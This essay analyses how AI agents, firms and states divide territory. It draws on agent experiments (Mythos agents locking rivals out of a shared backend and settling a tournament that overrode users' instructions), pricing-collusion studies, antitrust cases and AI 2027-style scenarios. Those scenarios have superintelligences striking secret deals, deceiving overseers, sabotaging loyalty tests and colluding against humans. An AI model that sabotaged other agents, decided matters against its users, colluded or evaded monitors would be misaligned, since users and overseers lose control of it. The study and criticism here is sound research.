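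The model may also have suspected that it was being tested. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 suspects this somewhat more often than many recent Claude models. When researchers suppressed such suspicions in other evaluations, its behaviour did not change dramatically, which makes it less likely that it made the truces only because it suspected a test.

The company that develops the models reported all these results in a blog post, without a technical paper or published code. An outside group could learn a good deal by repeating the experiment with agents from several developers and with fewer administrative rights.

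### Truces that followed a lockout

In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent locked out the others, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Hyrax claims that Mythos-class models "typically" attacked first and cleaned up afterwards. Anthropic makes a slightly weaker claim, that these models often lock out other agents before resolving a conflict productively, and it reports reversals in only some runs. The 98% figure for Mythos 5 therefore measures how conflicts ended, not how often agents treated each other well throughout.

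Deterrence does not easily explain why these agents gave back the access they had taken, because an agent that has locked out its rivals has much less to fear from them. Something other than fear of the rivals must have contributed, perhaps a trained concern for the people the other agents worked for. The winner might also have expected a person to find the lockout and object.

That makes the restraint harder to rely on. If deterrence maintains a boundary, one can estimate how a change in payoffs would affect it, but a boundary that depends on the winner reconsidering could disappear when a developer retrains the model. The agents that were locked out also lost time before the truce, and an hour without access to a live service could do lasting damage.

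Anthropic found that Mythos 5 occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 does, so its high truce rate does not mean that it is generally more careful than earlier models. A more capable agent can also lock the others out faster, leaving them less time to explain themselves.

### Tournaments and the instructions they replaced

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents came up with a contest in which they wrote the backend in each language, compared how well the versions performed and kept the winner.

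In the example Anthropic describes, the Rust agent proposed that everyone agree on an objective test whose result they could all check. In its private reasoning, the agent noted that Rust would probably win, called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled", and warned itself not to appear to be picking a measure because it favoured Rust. The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost, gave up the codebase politely and abandoned their users' instructions.

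The winner took the whole codebase and the losers kept nothing, so this was not a division of spheres. Although one of the contestants had chosen the odds, it was closer to Fearon's lottery for an indivisible prize.

How bad a deal the losers accepted depends on what they expected from continuing to fight. Suppose the backend is worth 100 to the agent that gets it, and each agent has a one-in-three chance of winning a fight. If Rust has a 90% chance of winning the test and the other languages have 5% each, the test is worth 90 to the Rust agent and 5 to each rival. A rival expects about 33 from a fight, minus the losses from fighting itself, so it should accept the test only if those losses would exceed 28. These odds are invented, but three copies of one model know the same things about programming languages, so the losers could probably tell who was likely to win.

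The other agents may have thought the fight would be very damaging. Or they may not have been bargaining for their users at all, and perhaps accepted performance as a fair way to choose a language, whichever agent it favoured. In that case the Rust agent proposed a rule they already shared rather than outwitting them. Copies of one model avoid the clash between rules of fairness that Stastny and colleagues studied, but their users might not choose the rule the copies share.

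Anthropic calls the tournament a "self-negotiated commitment device", but it describes nothing that bound the losers except their willingness to accept the result. The losers had no territory that the winner could threaten in retaliation. The agreement had to last only until the end of a run of at most four hours, which is too short to show whether the losers would have stayed out for weeks.

According to *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because the agents' agreement dropped two of the three users' requirements. That is true, but any outcome that left one language running would have disappointed at least two users. The tournament instead deprived the users of the decision about whose instructions should give way.

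That decision could matter a great deal. A user might ask for Go because the people who will maintain the service know it, or for TypeScript because the rest of the product uses it. A performance test doesn't measure either of these things. The agents could have run the same tournament, given their users the results as a useful comparison, and waited for them to decide. Instead, they treated the result as final and made a choice that nobody had delegated to them.

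An agent that stops also fails to carry out its instructions, but stopping is easier to justify, because continuing would mean sabotaging somebody else's work, and explaining the conflict lets a person resolve it. The agents in the tournament breached their duty by settling the conflict without the users, which would have been a breach even if the test had been perfectly fair.

Collusion is too strong a word for the arrangement, because nobody had asked the three agents to compete or to check one another. Still, as in Anthropic's pricing game, the people who lost out took no part in the agreement. If the agents had worked for rival companies, agreeing to hand the whole project to one agent would have looked much more like an illegal deal.

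### Agents that kept to their own files

In Anthropic's 12-hour experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents worked on a text-based fantasy game for the browser, a task they could divide among themselves. The agents shared one goal, could talk on a forum and knew about each other from the start.

Agents proposed changes through pull requests, which are requests to merge work into the main version of the code. If two changes to the same lines conflict, somebody has to reconcile them. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, or about 11 and 12 per agent, but few were merged. The share that the agents merged fell as groups grew, most steeply for these two models.

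To find out how the newer models avoided such conflicts, Anthropic measured code sharing. For each file an agent worked on, the researchers calculated what proportion other agents had written. They then averaged these proportions, giving more weight to files in which the agent had written a larger share. For example, suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 30% of another. Others wrote 10% of the first and 70% of the second, so its score is

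(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.25

An agent scores 0 if it works only in files it wrote alone, and close to 1 if it adds a few lines to many files written by others. The researchers reported the median agent's score in each group.

Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but the typical agent scored low on a scale from 0 to 1, and Anthropic concludes that they had "solved" the problem of conflicts by hardly working together. Sonnet 5 was the only model that both shared files and merged most of its work, but it also scored low, so it was only a partial exception.

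This pattern fits the biologists' rule that whoever arrives first keeps the territory. An agent that needs more space can create another file. The agents would not have needed to negotiate such a boundary, and Anthropic describes no agreement about who owned what.

The measure cannot show whether anything enforced the boundary. An agent may have avoided another's file because it expected trouble with the owner, because editing unfamiliar code takes longer, or because it had learned that conflicting changes tend to fail. In the last two cases, the agents stayed apart without any understanding between them. Researchers could test for enforcement by having one agent rewrite part of another's file and seeing whether the owner restored it, objected on the forum or changed the intruder's files in return. The measure also counts only who wrote the code, so agents that planned their work together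 on the forum could still score 0.

Instructions about organisation made little difference. Some groups were told to form teams, some were given a list of roles, and some had a chief executive whose assignments the others were to follow. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* objects that the chief executive had no power to cancel work or control budgets. An orchestrator with real authority might have done better, and could also have prevented the conflict over the backend by choosing one language before the agents started.

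A user can also divide the work among agents in advance. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 brings 1M token context and agent teams*, an Anthropic spokesperson describes a feature that splits a project among several agents, "each owning its piece". The people responsible know about that division and can change it. When agents keep to their own files without being told to, the user may not notice which parts of the project only one agent has worked on.

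Agents lose little by keeping apart if their pieces of work do not depend on one another. In another experiment, 45 Mythos Preview agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. They found 266 flaws, while separate agents with assigned search areas found 21 using about a quarter as much text. Much of the larger group's advantage came from its bigger budget and from searching outside the assigned areas. Within the core areas, both methods used similar amounts of text per flaw. Both groups found only 12 of the same flaws, so the agents with assigned areas had missed many.

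A game depends much more on how its parts fit together. If every agent keeps to its own files, the agents may not notice that the combat system and the map rest on different assumptions. The experiment does not show how much this hurt the games. All of them, including Sonnet 5's, were bad, with baffling interfaces and steep learning curves, and Anthropic blames the models' poor taste.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview kept largely to their own files in the game but sabotaged their rivals in the conflict over the backend. The game offered more space than the backend, which probably explains part of the difference, but the game's agents also had a common goal and a place to talk.

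Agents don't always divide a resource just because it can be divided. Anthropic also had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate. They could have taken turns, but each kept sending requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Unlike a file, which carries a record of who wrote it, an empty slot in a queue has nothing to show whose turn it is.

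## What firms, states and deployed AI agents have been observed to do

AI agents in experiments interact for a few hours or a few hundred simulated rounds, whereas firms and states have kept out of each other's territory for years, with real money and land at stake. But researchers can't copy a real market and force one side to cheat in the copy, so they usually have to infer why the parties stayed apart.

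### Airlines and car makers

In *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, Ciliberto and Williams (2012) tested whether US airlines compete less fiercely with rivals they meet on many routes. They used a 10% sample of domestic tickets from 2006 to 2008, covering 17 airlines and 6,366 routes, and counted how many routes each pair of airlines had in common.

They then estimated how much weight each airline gave to its rivals' profits when it set fares. If an airline raises a fare, some passengers switch to a rival. A competing airline treats them as lost, while a colluding airline counts the rival's profit on them as a gain. The study multiplies that gain by a conduct parameter, which is 0 if the airline ignores the rival's profit and 1 if it values that profit as much as its own. With m as the number of shared routes in thousands, the estimated parameter is

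e<sup>x</sup>/(1 + e<sup>x</sup>), where x = −3.167 + 5.785m

For some pairs in the first half of 2007, this gives:

| Airlines | Shared routes | Conduct parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Delta and US Airways | 1,150 | 0.97 |
| American and Delta | 855 | 0.86 |
| Delta and AirTran | 455 | 0.37 |
| American and JetBlue | 84 | 0.06 |
| Delta and Alaska | 35 | 0.05 |

Coordination between airlines ranged from almost none when they shared few routes to nearly full when they shared many. According to the model, another 128 shared routes would raise fares by 1% to 6% where airlines had few or a moderate number in common, and barely change fares where they already coordinated.

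The parameters in the table are not separate measurements, because one formula produces them for every pair. Most pairs with a lot of contact are two large, long-established airlines, while many pairs with little contact include a low-cost airline. If established airlines compete less with one another for some other reason, that would appear in the results as an effect of contact. The model also describes a single round of price-setting, so it can't show whether airlines competed less because they feared retaliation.

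More importantly for detecting a division of spheres, the study measures coordination on routes that both airlines fly. If two airlines split the country perfectly, they would share no routes, and the formula would give them a parameter of 0.04, which looks like competition.

Leheyda (2008), in *Geographical and Multi-product Linkages of Markets*, found a much weaker effect among car makers in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom between 1970 and 1999. Firms present in more markets did not behave significantly less competitively, and their prices were only about 0.2% higher for each additional market. Leheyda also looked for spheres of influence, meaning markets where one firm is strong, perhaps because of lower costs, and its rivals respect that position. Leheyda found only indirect support for them and had difficulty choosing between the models meant to test for them directly.

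The two studies may disagree partly because of their methods. Whatever makes a market profitable can both raise prices and attract particular firms, which makes contact look more or less important than it is. To reduce this bias, Leheyda adjusted for fixed differences between markets. When Ciliberto and Williams did the same across all their routes, the link between contact and fares was weak, and in one version slightly negative. They found a strong link across all routes only when they used data on how many airport gates each airline leased. Gate leases affect which routes an airline flies but change slowly, so they help separate the effect of contact from that of a route's current profitability.

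A study of school milk contracts in Ohio comes closer to a division of territory. As Byford and Gans summarise it, Robert Porter and Douglas Zona found that two suppliers near Cincinnati had probably colluded by not bidding aggressively for each other's customers. Both still submitted bids outside their own areas, so anyone who checked only whether both took part would have thought they were competing.

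### A boundary between two newspapers

The dispute between the Australian publishers Rural Press and Waikerie Printing is unusually well documented because the courts examined what the managers had said and written. The High Court of Australia's judgment in *Rural Press Limited v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2003) describes how an old boundary between the two publishers broke down and how Rural Press restored it.

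A Rural Press subsidiary published a newspaper in Murray Bridge, South Australia, and regarded the nearby town of Mannum as part of its area. Waikerie Printing published the *River News* further up the River Murray and sold only a few copies in Mannum. In July 1997, a reorganisation of local government created a new council that covered parts of both newspapers' areas. John Pick, the managing editor of the *River News*, wanted to carry the council's notices and advertisements throughout the council's territory. He began covering Mannum without telling his own company's owners or Rural Press.

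The newspapers' boundary no longer matched the political map, and the new council gave Pick an obvious reason to cross it. He also resembles the manager in Byford and Gans's model who expands into a rival's market without knowing about an arrangement, although the judgment does not show that an arrangement existed before 1997.

Rural Press noticed almost at once, and by 1 August its local manager was recommending a free newspaper in the Riverland, the area around Waikerie. When her superiors hesitated, she complained that "we are looking like wimps". Over the next eight months, Rural Press managers repeatedly told Waikerie that they might have to start a rival newspaper in the Riverland. In April 1998, one of Waikerie's owners agreed to pull the *River News* back to a line 40 kilometres north of Mannum. Rural Press then took no further steps towards a Riverland newspaper.

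According to Rural Press, Waikerie had earned only $5,000 to $10,000 from moving into Mannum. A slightly larger loss in the Riverland would have made the move unprofitable, so the threat worked without Rural Press having to carry it out. Waikerie gave up a profitable business, while Rural Press gave up only a newspaper that it seems to have considered mainly as a way to retaliate.

Rural Press argued that there had been no arrangement because Waikerie had simply decided to retreat under a commercial threat. The High Court rejected this because the conversations showed that each side understood what it would get in return. The court also cited a draft letter in which a manager wrote of wanting "to reach an understanding" about where each company would publish. Rural Press sent neither that draft nor the version its managing director had reworded because he was worried about competition law.

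The court also found that the retreat had harmed readers and advertisers. While the *River News* competed in Mannum, it offered lower advertising rates, and the Murray Bridge newspaper added two pages of local news. Sprinter's *Rural Press and Waikerie Printing House verdict upheld* reports that Rural Press and its subsidiary had to pay $600,000, and two executives $70,000 each. The competition regulator, the ACCC, failed to persuade the court that Rural Press had also misused its market power.

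If Pick had stayed in his own area, the newspapers could have remained apart without any threats, and a court would have had nothing to examine. Byford and Gans regard the case as an exception because the investigation started with a breach of the boundary rather than with the boundary itself.

### How long cartels last

Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed research on cartels in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006). The cartels lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed within a year and others survived for more than a decade.

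Cheating ended some cartels, but Levenstein and Suslow concluded that cartels had more trouble with new competitors and with adapting their agreements when conditions changed. This fits the theory of market division, in which a newcomer has no territory to lose and a boundary can fail when one side's territory grows in value. The cartels that survived often had formal ways to renegotiate, monitor members and exclude outsiders. Two AI agents with an unspoken boundary would have none of these unless they could develop them without communicating.

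Researchers can only measure cartels that operated openly, where that was legal, or that somebody exposed. A tacit division that nobody noticed would not appear in the data, so an average duration of five years is a poor guide to how long such a division would last.

### When staying out is illegal

US law treats an agreement to divide territory very differently from two firms staying apart without one.

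BRG and Harcourt Brace Jovanovich sold competing bar exam preparation courses in Georgia until 1980, when Harcourt agreed to leave the state to BRG and BRG agreed not to compete with it elsewhere. Harcourt licensed its materials to BRG and took a share of the revenue. The price of the course rose from $150 to more than $400. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the agreement was unlawful on its face, so the students suing did not have to prove that it had harmed competition. The Court ruled this way even though BRG had never competed outside Georgia, so firms can break the law by reserving separate markets for each other even if they did not previously share them.

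Australian law was less strict at the time of the Rural Press case. Two of the High Court judges imagined two hairdressers on the same street who agree that one will serve men and the other women. They thought it would be surprising if this agreement broke the law, because it might do little harm to competition.

*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) concerned regional telephone companies that had mostly stayed out of one another's areas after Congress opened local service to competition. Customers sued, claiming the companies had agreed to stay out. The Supreme Court accepted that such a pattern could sometimes point to an illegal agreement, but held that it did not here, because the companies had been protected monopolies for decades. Each might have stayed in its own area without an agreement, expecting its neighbours to do the same. The complaint therefore failed before the customers could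 demand internal documents.

The Court's innocent explanation is very close to a tacit understanding, but under *Twombly* such an expectation does not by itself make an agreement.

The same distinction would apply to firms that use AI agents. If two agents exchange messages dividing up customers, a court could treat the case much like *Palmer*, although it would have to decide whether the agents' agreement counts as their owners'. If the agents never exchange a message, the customers would have only the pattern of sales as evidence. In Lin and colleagues' market, each firm withdrew from the product that cost it more to make, so the pattern has an obvious lawful explanation. Some of the agents' notes about retaliation might cast doubt on that explanation, but private plaintiffs would usually see them only after their complaint survived a motion to dismiss.

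### A proposal to test agents before they make market decisions

*Position* (2026), a conference paper by Matthew Riemer and colleagues, argues for a new rule to close this gap in the law. Firms would have to show how an AI agent behaves in realistic market situations before letting it make decisions such as setting prices. Until an agent passed, regulators would assume it was likely to collude.

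The proposal is based on pricing experiments with agents running the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The agents tended to collude even when prompted not to. The researchers could also steer them towards extreme collusion or strong competition, and another language model could not tell the difference from the agents' written reasoning. If that holds more widely, a firm's instructions and an agent's written reasoning would not be reliable evidence of whether the agent colludes, and regulators would have to test its behaviour.

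Some models ignore instructions not to collude, but in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, GPT-5-mini agents cut their prices almost to cost after receiving them. This result weakens the case for assuming that all reasoning agents will collude, and it is a reason to test each agent separately.

*Position* considers the objection that simple simulated markets exaggerate collusion, since real firms face uncertain demand, changing competitors and regulators. It replies that real markets also have features that help firms coordinate, such as stable rivals and predictable seasons, and that agents able to collude without these features should collude at least as well with them. That doesn't follow for every market. In the experiments described earlier, collusion weakened with more than three sellers or when one firm could not see its rival's past prices, and many real markets meet both conditions.

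Another objection is that the law allows people to collude tacitly, so it should not hold machines to a stricter standard. *Position* answers that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it difficult and unstable, and AI agents may not. This argument is reasonable for prices, where rivals have to settle on one of many possible levels, but weaker for territory. The telephone companies only had to stay where they already were, which people can do as easily as software. If tacit division of territory deserves a stricter rule because it is easy, that is a reason to apply the rule to human managers too.

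Critics may say that courts can adapt existing law by looking at the effects of a firm's conduct instead of its intentions. California has moved partly in this direction with a law that protects people who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy. According to the paper, however, high prices and stable market shares often have lawful causes, so judging by effects alone could punish innocent firms.

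Finally, developers might prevent collusion by making agents more random or training them separately, or customers might deter it by avoiding firms whose agents raise prices. According to the paper, neither would probably be enough, because its agents colluded despite considerable randomness and firms have an incentive to choose software that increases their profits.

An examiner could check whether an agent divides markets by running the forced-entry test described earlier and by lowering the agent's costs in the other market to see whether it still stays out. The result would apply only to the version tested, so a firm that retrained the agent or changed its prompt might need a new certificate.

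### Britain and Russia in Persia

States can divide territory openly because no competition authority has power over them. In the Anglo-Russian Convention of August 1907, Britain and Russia settled their rivalry in three countries, with a different arrangement for each.

In the Anglo-Russian Convention of 1907, Britain and Russia divided Persia, now Iran, into a Russian zone in the north, a British zone in the south-east and a neutral zone between them. Each promised not to seek concessions for railways, banks, telegraphs and similar businesses in the other's zone, and not to oppose the other's requests there. Either could seek concessions in the neutral zone. Russia accepted that Afghanistan lay outside its sphere of influence, and both powers agreed to stay out of Tibet's internal affairs and deal with it only through China. Both powers also promised to respect Persia's independence, but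 the Persian government had no part in drafting the convention.

The neutral zone kept the two powers from sharing a border in Persia, so a small move by one would not immediately threaten the other, but it also left them territory to argue over. In 1908, prospectors working under a British concession found oil there, which made the zone much more valuable to Britain. In 1915, when the two countries were allies in the First World War, Russia agreed that Britain could absorb most of it. In return, Britain accepted Russia's claim to Constantinople and the nearby straits. The arrangement survived a large change in the territory's value because the parties could negotiate openly and exchange other concessions for the change.

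The Bolshevik government renounced the convention in early 1918, a little over ten years after Russia signed it. Treaties usually remain in force after a change of government, but the Bolsheviks rejected many of the commitments they had inherited.

Britain soon tried to extend its influence over all of Persia. In 1919, it signed an agreement with the Persian government that would have put British advisers in charge of reforming the army and finances, but the Persian parliament never ratified it. Britain had respected the northern zone while a strong Russia stood behind it, which suggests that Russian power had restrained Britain more than its promise had. Britain also had a new reason to move north, since it feared the Bolsheviks would spread their revolution there.

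### AI agents in actual use

There is much less evidence about deployed AI agents. Anthropic found agents shutting one another down in a shared folder. Unlike the two newspapers, these agents had no established areas to return to. They also all needed the same limited resources.

*AI agents are learning to work together* (Anderson and i24NEWS, 2026) describes several security incidents reported in 2026 in which groups of agents pooled their efforts. Agents in such a group may take on different roles, but they are dividing up shared work and have no rival domains to stay out of.

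None of these cases shows deployed systems with different owners dividing customers, files or infrastructure between them. The legal actions over pricing software that *Position* mentions don't either, because they concern prices in markets that the firms share. The US Department of Justice has examined software that uses firms' private data to help them coordinate, and the Federal Trade Commission has examined whether Amazon's pricing algorithms encouraged competitors to raise their prices.

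The lack of a known case is weak evidence that AI systems rarely divide territory, because staying out of a rival's market produces no sale, complaint or error message. The agent's owner may see only that it is concentrating on profitable work. Owners could find out more by checking whether the agent ever considered entering the rival's market, what it expected to happen if it did, and whether it stayed out after entry had become clearly profitable.

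## Arguments and scenarios about far more capable AI systems

People could switch off every AI agent in the experiments, and none controlled a factory or an army. No experiment shows how AI systems would divide territory if they could out-plan any human and command factories and armies. Writers who discuss such systems use scenarios and arguments from economics, law and game theory.

### The deals in *AI 2027*

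The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025). In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, race to build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every mental task. Late in 2027, OpenBrain finds signs that its best model is working against it. The scenario has two endings, one in which OpenBrain slows down and one in which it carries on, and in both the American and Chinese systems strike a secret bargain.

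In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain builds Safer-4, which wants what its American overseers want. In July 2028 the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, secretly approaches it. DeepCent-2 does not care about China and wants computing power and resources to pursue research forever. The two systems reach a deal more by calculation than by negotiation. Safer-4's side is stronger, so it gets the property rights to most of the resources in space, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 also lets Safer-4 do almost anything it likes on Earth, and would even let it overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few more percent of space.

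Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 don't trust each other, so they design a third system, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce their treaty. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. The United States and China gradually replace their old chips with these under a public peace treaty, which Consensus-1 also enforces. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, but DeepCent-2 tells China's leaders only about the public treaty. Around 2030, China's leaders fall in a coup that the AI systems had planned for years.

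In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain's Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 are both hostile to people. They agree to support each other's interests against humans, and each urges its own country to arm. In 2029 they propose that Consensus-1 replace them both. The two governments believe Consensus-1 will want everyone to flourish, but it pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everybody. The two systems don't divide territory in this ending, because a single successor takes all of it.

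The enforcement works best once the replacement is well under way. If one side breaks the deal when 30% of its infrastructure runs the new system, it has to fight that 30% as well as its rival. At 2%, it would face little resistance from its own infrastructure, although the two sides could reduce this problem by replacing their most important chips first. A harder problem is that each designer has to be sure the other has not hidden a bias in Consensus-1. *AI 2027* assumes that anyone who can make a superintelligence follow a set of instructions can also make it follow a treaty. That may be true of a single designer, but when two design the system together, the weaker might not recognise a bias the stronger had built in.

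AI 2027 is a forecast scenario informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It compares predicting the behavior of systems more capable than the best humans to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. At publication, the forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for such systems, but their median estimates were later.

A sequel, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), has three AI systems: Deep-2 and Agent-4, which are hostile to people, and Elara-3, which is loyal to the United States. They agree that Deep-2 gets half of space and the other two get a quarter each, with Elara-3 also keeping Earth. Consensus-1 again enforces the deal. The author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it enforced a treaty that served many nations. Both ran into problems, and the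 author could not tell whether that reflected reality or a lack of imagination. The author also thought the deal could plausibly collapse, but wrote the version in which it holds, largely because that was easier to work out. The two scenarios' similar endings are therefore not independent predictions.

The sequel's division is surprisingly generous to the hostile systems, which obtain 75% of space even though they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. In Fearon's model, a party with a 10% chance of winning could get 75% only if its opponent considered the harm from a war at least as bad as losing 65% of the prize. The sequel's explanation is that Elara-3 dreads the destruction and prefers a small certain share to a gamble, while its opponents would accept the gamble. If that is right, a system may get a smaller share because it cares about the people a war would kill.

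### Why a deal between AIs might exclude people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expect advanced AIs to be able to make deals with one another that exclude humans. Two claims in their online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, would explain the exclusion: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. Such a system would reward people for cooperating only while it needed them.

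Yudkowsky had argued earlier that superintelligences could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, much as the programs in a program equilibrium do. In his view, people could not take part because they cannot reliably reason about such code. He expected twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate and leave humanity out.

Some people hope that AIs would deal fairly to protect their reputations, since an AI that cheats would lose trading partners. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page of the supplement, lists this among the arguments that Yudkowsky and Soares answer. Even if concern for reputation kept AIs fair to one another, it wouldn't protect people much. An AI could be honest with the partners whose trade it needs and still cheat anyone whose trade it doesn't need, as long as those partners don't mind.

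Another hope is that people could set the AIs against one another, since systems that don't share human goals probably don't share each other's either. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that they would ally anyway. Colonial rivals also cooperated, as Britain and Germany did in their 1890 treaty.

But powers at a disadvantage also seek local allies. The weaker of two AI systems might get a better offer from a government that still controls power stations and chip factories than from the stronger system. DeepCent-2 does not seek such an alliance, and by July 2028 the Chinese government has little left to offer it. Much therefore depends on whether the systems can make a deal before people lose the means to reward or punish them.

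Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends building AI tools for deal-making in advance. These might help people take part in negotiations they could not follow alone, though they would still have to trust the tools. In *AI 2027*, China has older models test DeepCent-2 for disloyalty. It passes, but the Americans suspect it sabotaged the tests.

### Whether many different systems would collude

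In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), the engineer Eric Drexler disputes the assumption that very capable AIs would naturally act together. He imagines many systems with different training and limited jobs, some proposing plans and others criticising them. To hide a bad plan, they would have to recognise one another as partners, agree on what to conceal and trust everyone else to conceal it too. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he restates an earlier version of the argument and asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish superintelligence.

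Suppose ten systems review a plan, and each has a 20% chance of reporting a problem that the others want to hide. If those chances are independent, the problem stays hidden only about 11% of the time. If the reviewers are copies of one model and all make the same choice, it stays hidden 80% of the time. Adding reviewers helps only if their choices differ, and the experiments with copies suggest that identical models often make the same choice.

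Drexler's argument is about how people could arrange AI systems, but developers might choose a different arrangement, such as one general system, which is simpler to run than a hundred specialists. In the race ending of "AI 2027", older models monitor Agent-5, but one of them, Agent-4, helped design it and is colluding with it. The argument is also much weaker for two powerful systems that can talk freely and meet repeatedly. Drexler's argument relies on reviewers that people can replace and that other reviewers could expose. American and Chinese systems that each control an army would not meet either condition.

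Specialised jobs can make it easier for AI systems to divide spheres of influence, because the jobs already define each system's sphere. If a critic never examines a certain proposer's plans, and that proposer never questions the critic's budget, they have divided spheres. To notice this, someone has to check the critic's work as well as the proposer's.

### Law as a boundary

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about whether future machines share their values and more about whether they share a legal system. Powerful machines would need property and contracts to deal with one another. If they seized what belonged to the weak, each would have reason to fear being next, so they could do better by keeping the existing rules than by replacing them. On this view, the rules that protect one AI's data centre from other AIs could also protect a human's house or shares in a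 company.

A general rule gives the weak some protection that a private treaty between two AIs doesn't, since it has to cover everyone it names. But the strong can write a rule that names only themselves. European states respected one another's property while taking land from people overseas, and English landowners used Parliament to enclose common land while property law stayed in force. AIs could tell humans apart from other AIs easily enough to do the same.

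In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the interviewer asks Salib, a law professor, whether a good outcome would let an AI do as it likes with Jupiter while humans do as they like with Earth. Salib describes an equilibrium of "ignoring each other", in which people and AIs pursue their own goals in a large world without even considering cooperation. He does not expect it to last under present law, because an AI with no rights has to fear that people will shut it down, people have to fear the AI, and each does better by disabling the other first. He proposes letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue, so that many small trades give both sides something to lose.

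Whether an AI would want those trades is disputed. *AI Rights for Human Safety* appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Its example is an AI that wants only to find prime numbers and does every job better than people. Any chip the AI assigns to another job is not finding primes, so it may pay people to do that job. This works as long as hiring people costs the AI less than using the chip. If a machine could do more than a worker with the same land and energy, the AI would gain more by taking those resources than by trading. Salib's remedy is therefore most convincing for a period in which AIs are useful and dangerous but cannot yet replace the human economy.

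### Boundaries as a meeting point for unlike minds

Andrew Critch wrote a series of essays on what he calls boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin and national borders. A boundary in his sense separates an interior from its surroundings. The outside affects the interior through one part of the boundary, and the interior acts on the outside through another. A virus that gets into a cell, or a person who opens someone else's letter, bypasses the part that should control what comes in.

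Critch thinks that minds with little else in common could naturally converge on respecting boundaries. Bargaining theory usually needs a starting point, the outcome if the parties reach no deal, but often leaves that outcome unspecified. One candidate is that each party keeps to its own side, which a system can recognise without knowing what the other wants. This would work as a focal point based on how living things are built instead of on shared culture. If he is right, two systems from different developers would find it easier to leave each other alone than to agree on what is fair.

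An AI's boundary is much less obvious. A model can exist as thousands of copies in rented data centres, with its memory in one country and its customers in another. One system might place only its weights inside its boundary, while another might include everything its work depends on. Pollution can also cross a clear boundary. In the race ending, the robot economy grows too fast to avoid polluting the areas where people live. The systems would have to agree on how much pollution counts as an intrusion, which would bring back the disagreements about fairness that the boundary was supposed to avoid.

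A system may also recognise a boundary without having a reason to respect it. Consensus-1 knows exactly where the human areas are and builds around them for about three months before deciding that people are in the way.

### Dividing territory or merging goals

Two systems could also stop competing by both adopting the same weighted mix of their goals, or by building a joint successor that pursues the mix. Some writers call this a values handshake. Dividing spheres of influence suits systems whose goals concern only what happens in their own sphere. If their goals also concern what happens in the other's sphere, a mix can be better for both.

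Brian Tomasik, who has written on the gains from compromise, considers people who value wild nature and people who want to spare wild animals from suffering. Suppose two AI systems have those goals. A wants as much wildlife as possible, B wants as little suffering as possible, and they are dividing a large region of space into two equal halves. They can use each half in three ways:

| Use of one half | Value to A | Value to B |
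|---|---|---|
| Wild ecosystems | 10 | 0 |
| No animals | 0 | 10 |
| Ecosystems designed so that animals suffer little | 8 | 8 |

If A and B each take one half and do as they like there, each gets 10 from its own half and nothing from the other's. If they use the designed ecosystems in both halves, each gets 16. Dividing the territory therefore leaves both worse off, even if each fully respects the border.

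The result depends on how much each cares about the other's half. If A counts events there at a fraction w of their full value, the compromise gives it 8 + 8w instead of the 10 it gets from the split, so it prefers the compromise only when w is above 0.25. DeepCent-2 hardly cares what happens on Earth, so a division suits it well. The compromise also has to be better than a halfway mix, because designed ecosystems worth only 5 to each side would never beat the split.

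Unequal power makes a merger riskier for the weaker side. If A is strong enough to get 90% of the territory, dividing it would give A 18 and B 2. Suppose they instead built a successor that gave A's goals a weight of 0.9 and B's 0.1. It would score each half at 9 with wild ecosystems and 8 with designed ones, so it would fill both halves with wild ecosystems and B would get nothing. A treaty requiring wild ecosystems in one half and designed ones in the other would give A the same 18 as division and B 8. The systems can get most of the gains from compromise without merging, as long as each can check what the other does with its land.

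The best argument for dividing territory rather than merging into a shared successor may be that compliance is easier to check. A ship on the wrong side of a border is easier to detect than a flaw in a successor's goals. A system that keeps its own territory can also still defend itself if it has made a mistake, whereas a merger is hard to undo. However, a merger leaves no separate party to betray the deal later, which may be why both *AI 2027* and its sequel use a joint system at least to enforce a division.

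Caring about the other's territory also exposes a system to extortion. B could threaten to fill its half with whatever A finds most horrible unless A gives up more. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote in 2025 about how much groups with different values could gain by trading, regard such threats as a serious obstacle. A system that wanted to avoid extortion might hide that it cares about the other half, and the two would then never discover the compromise.

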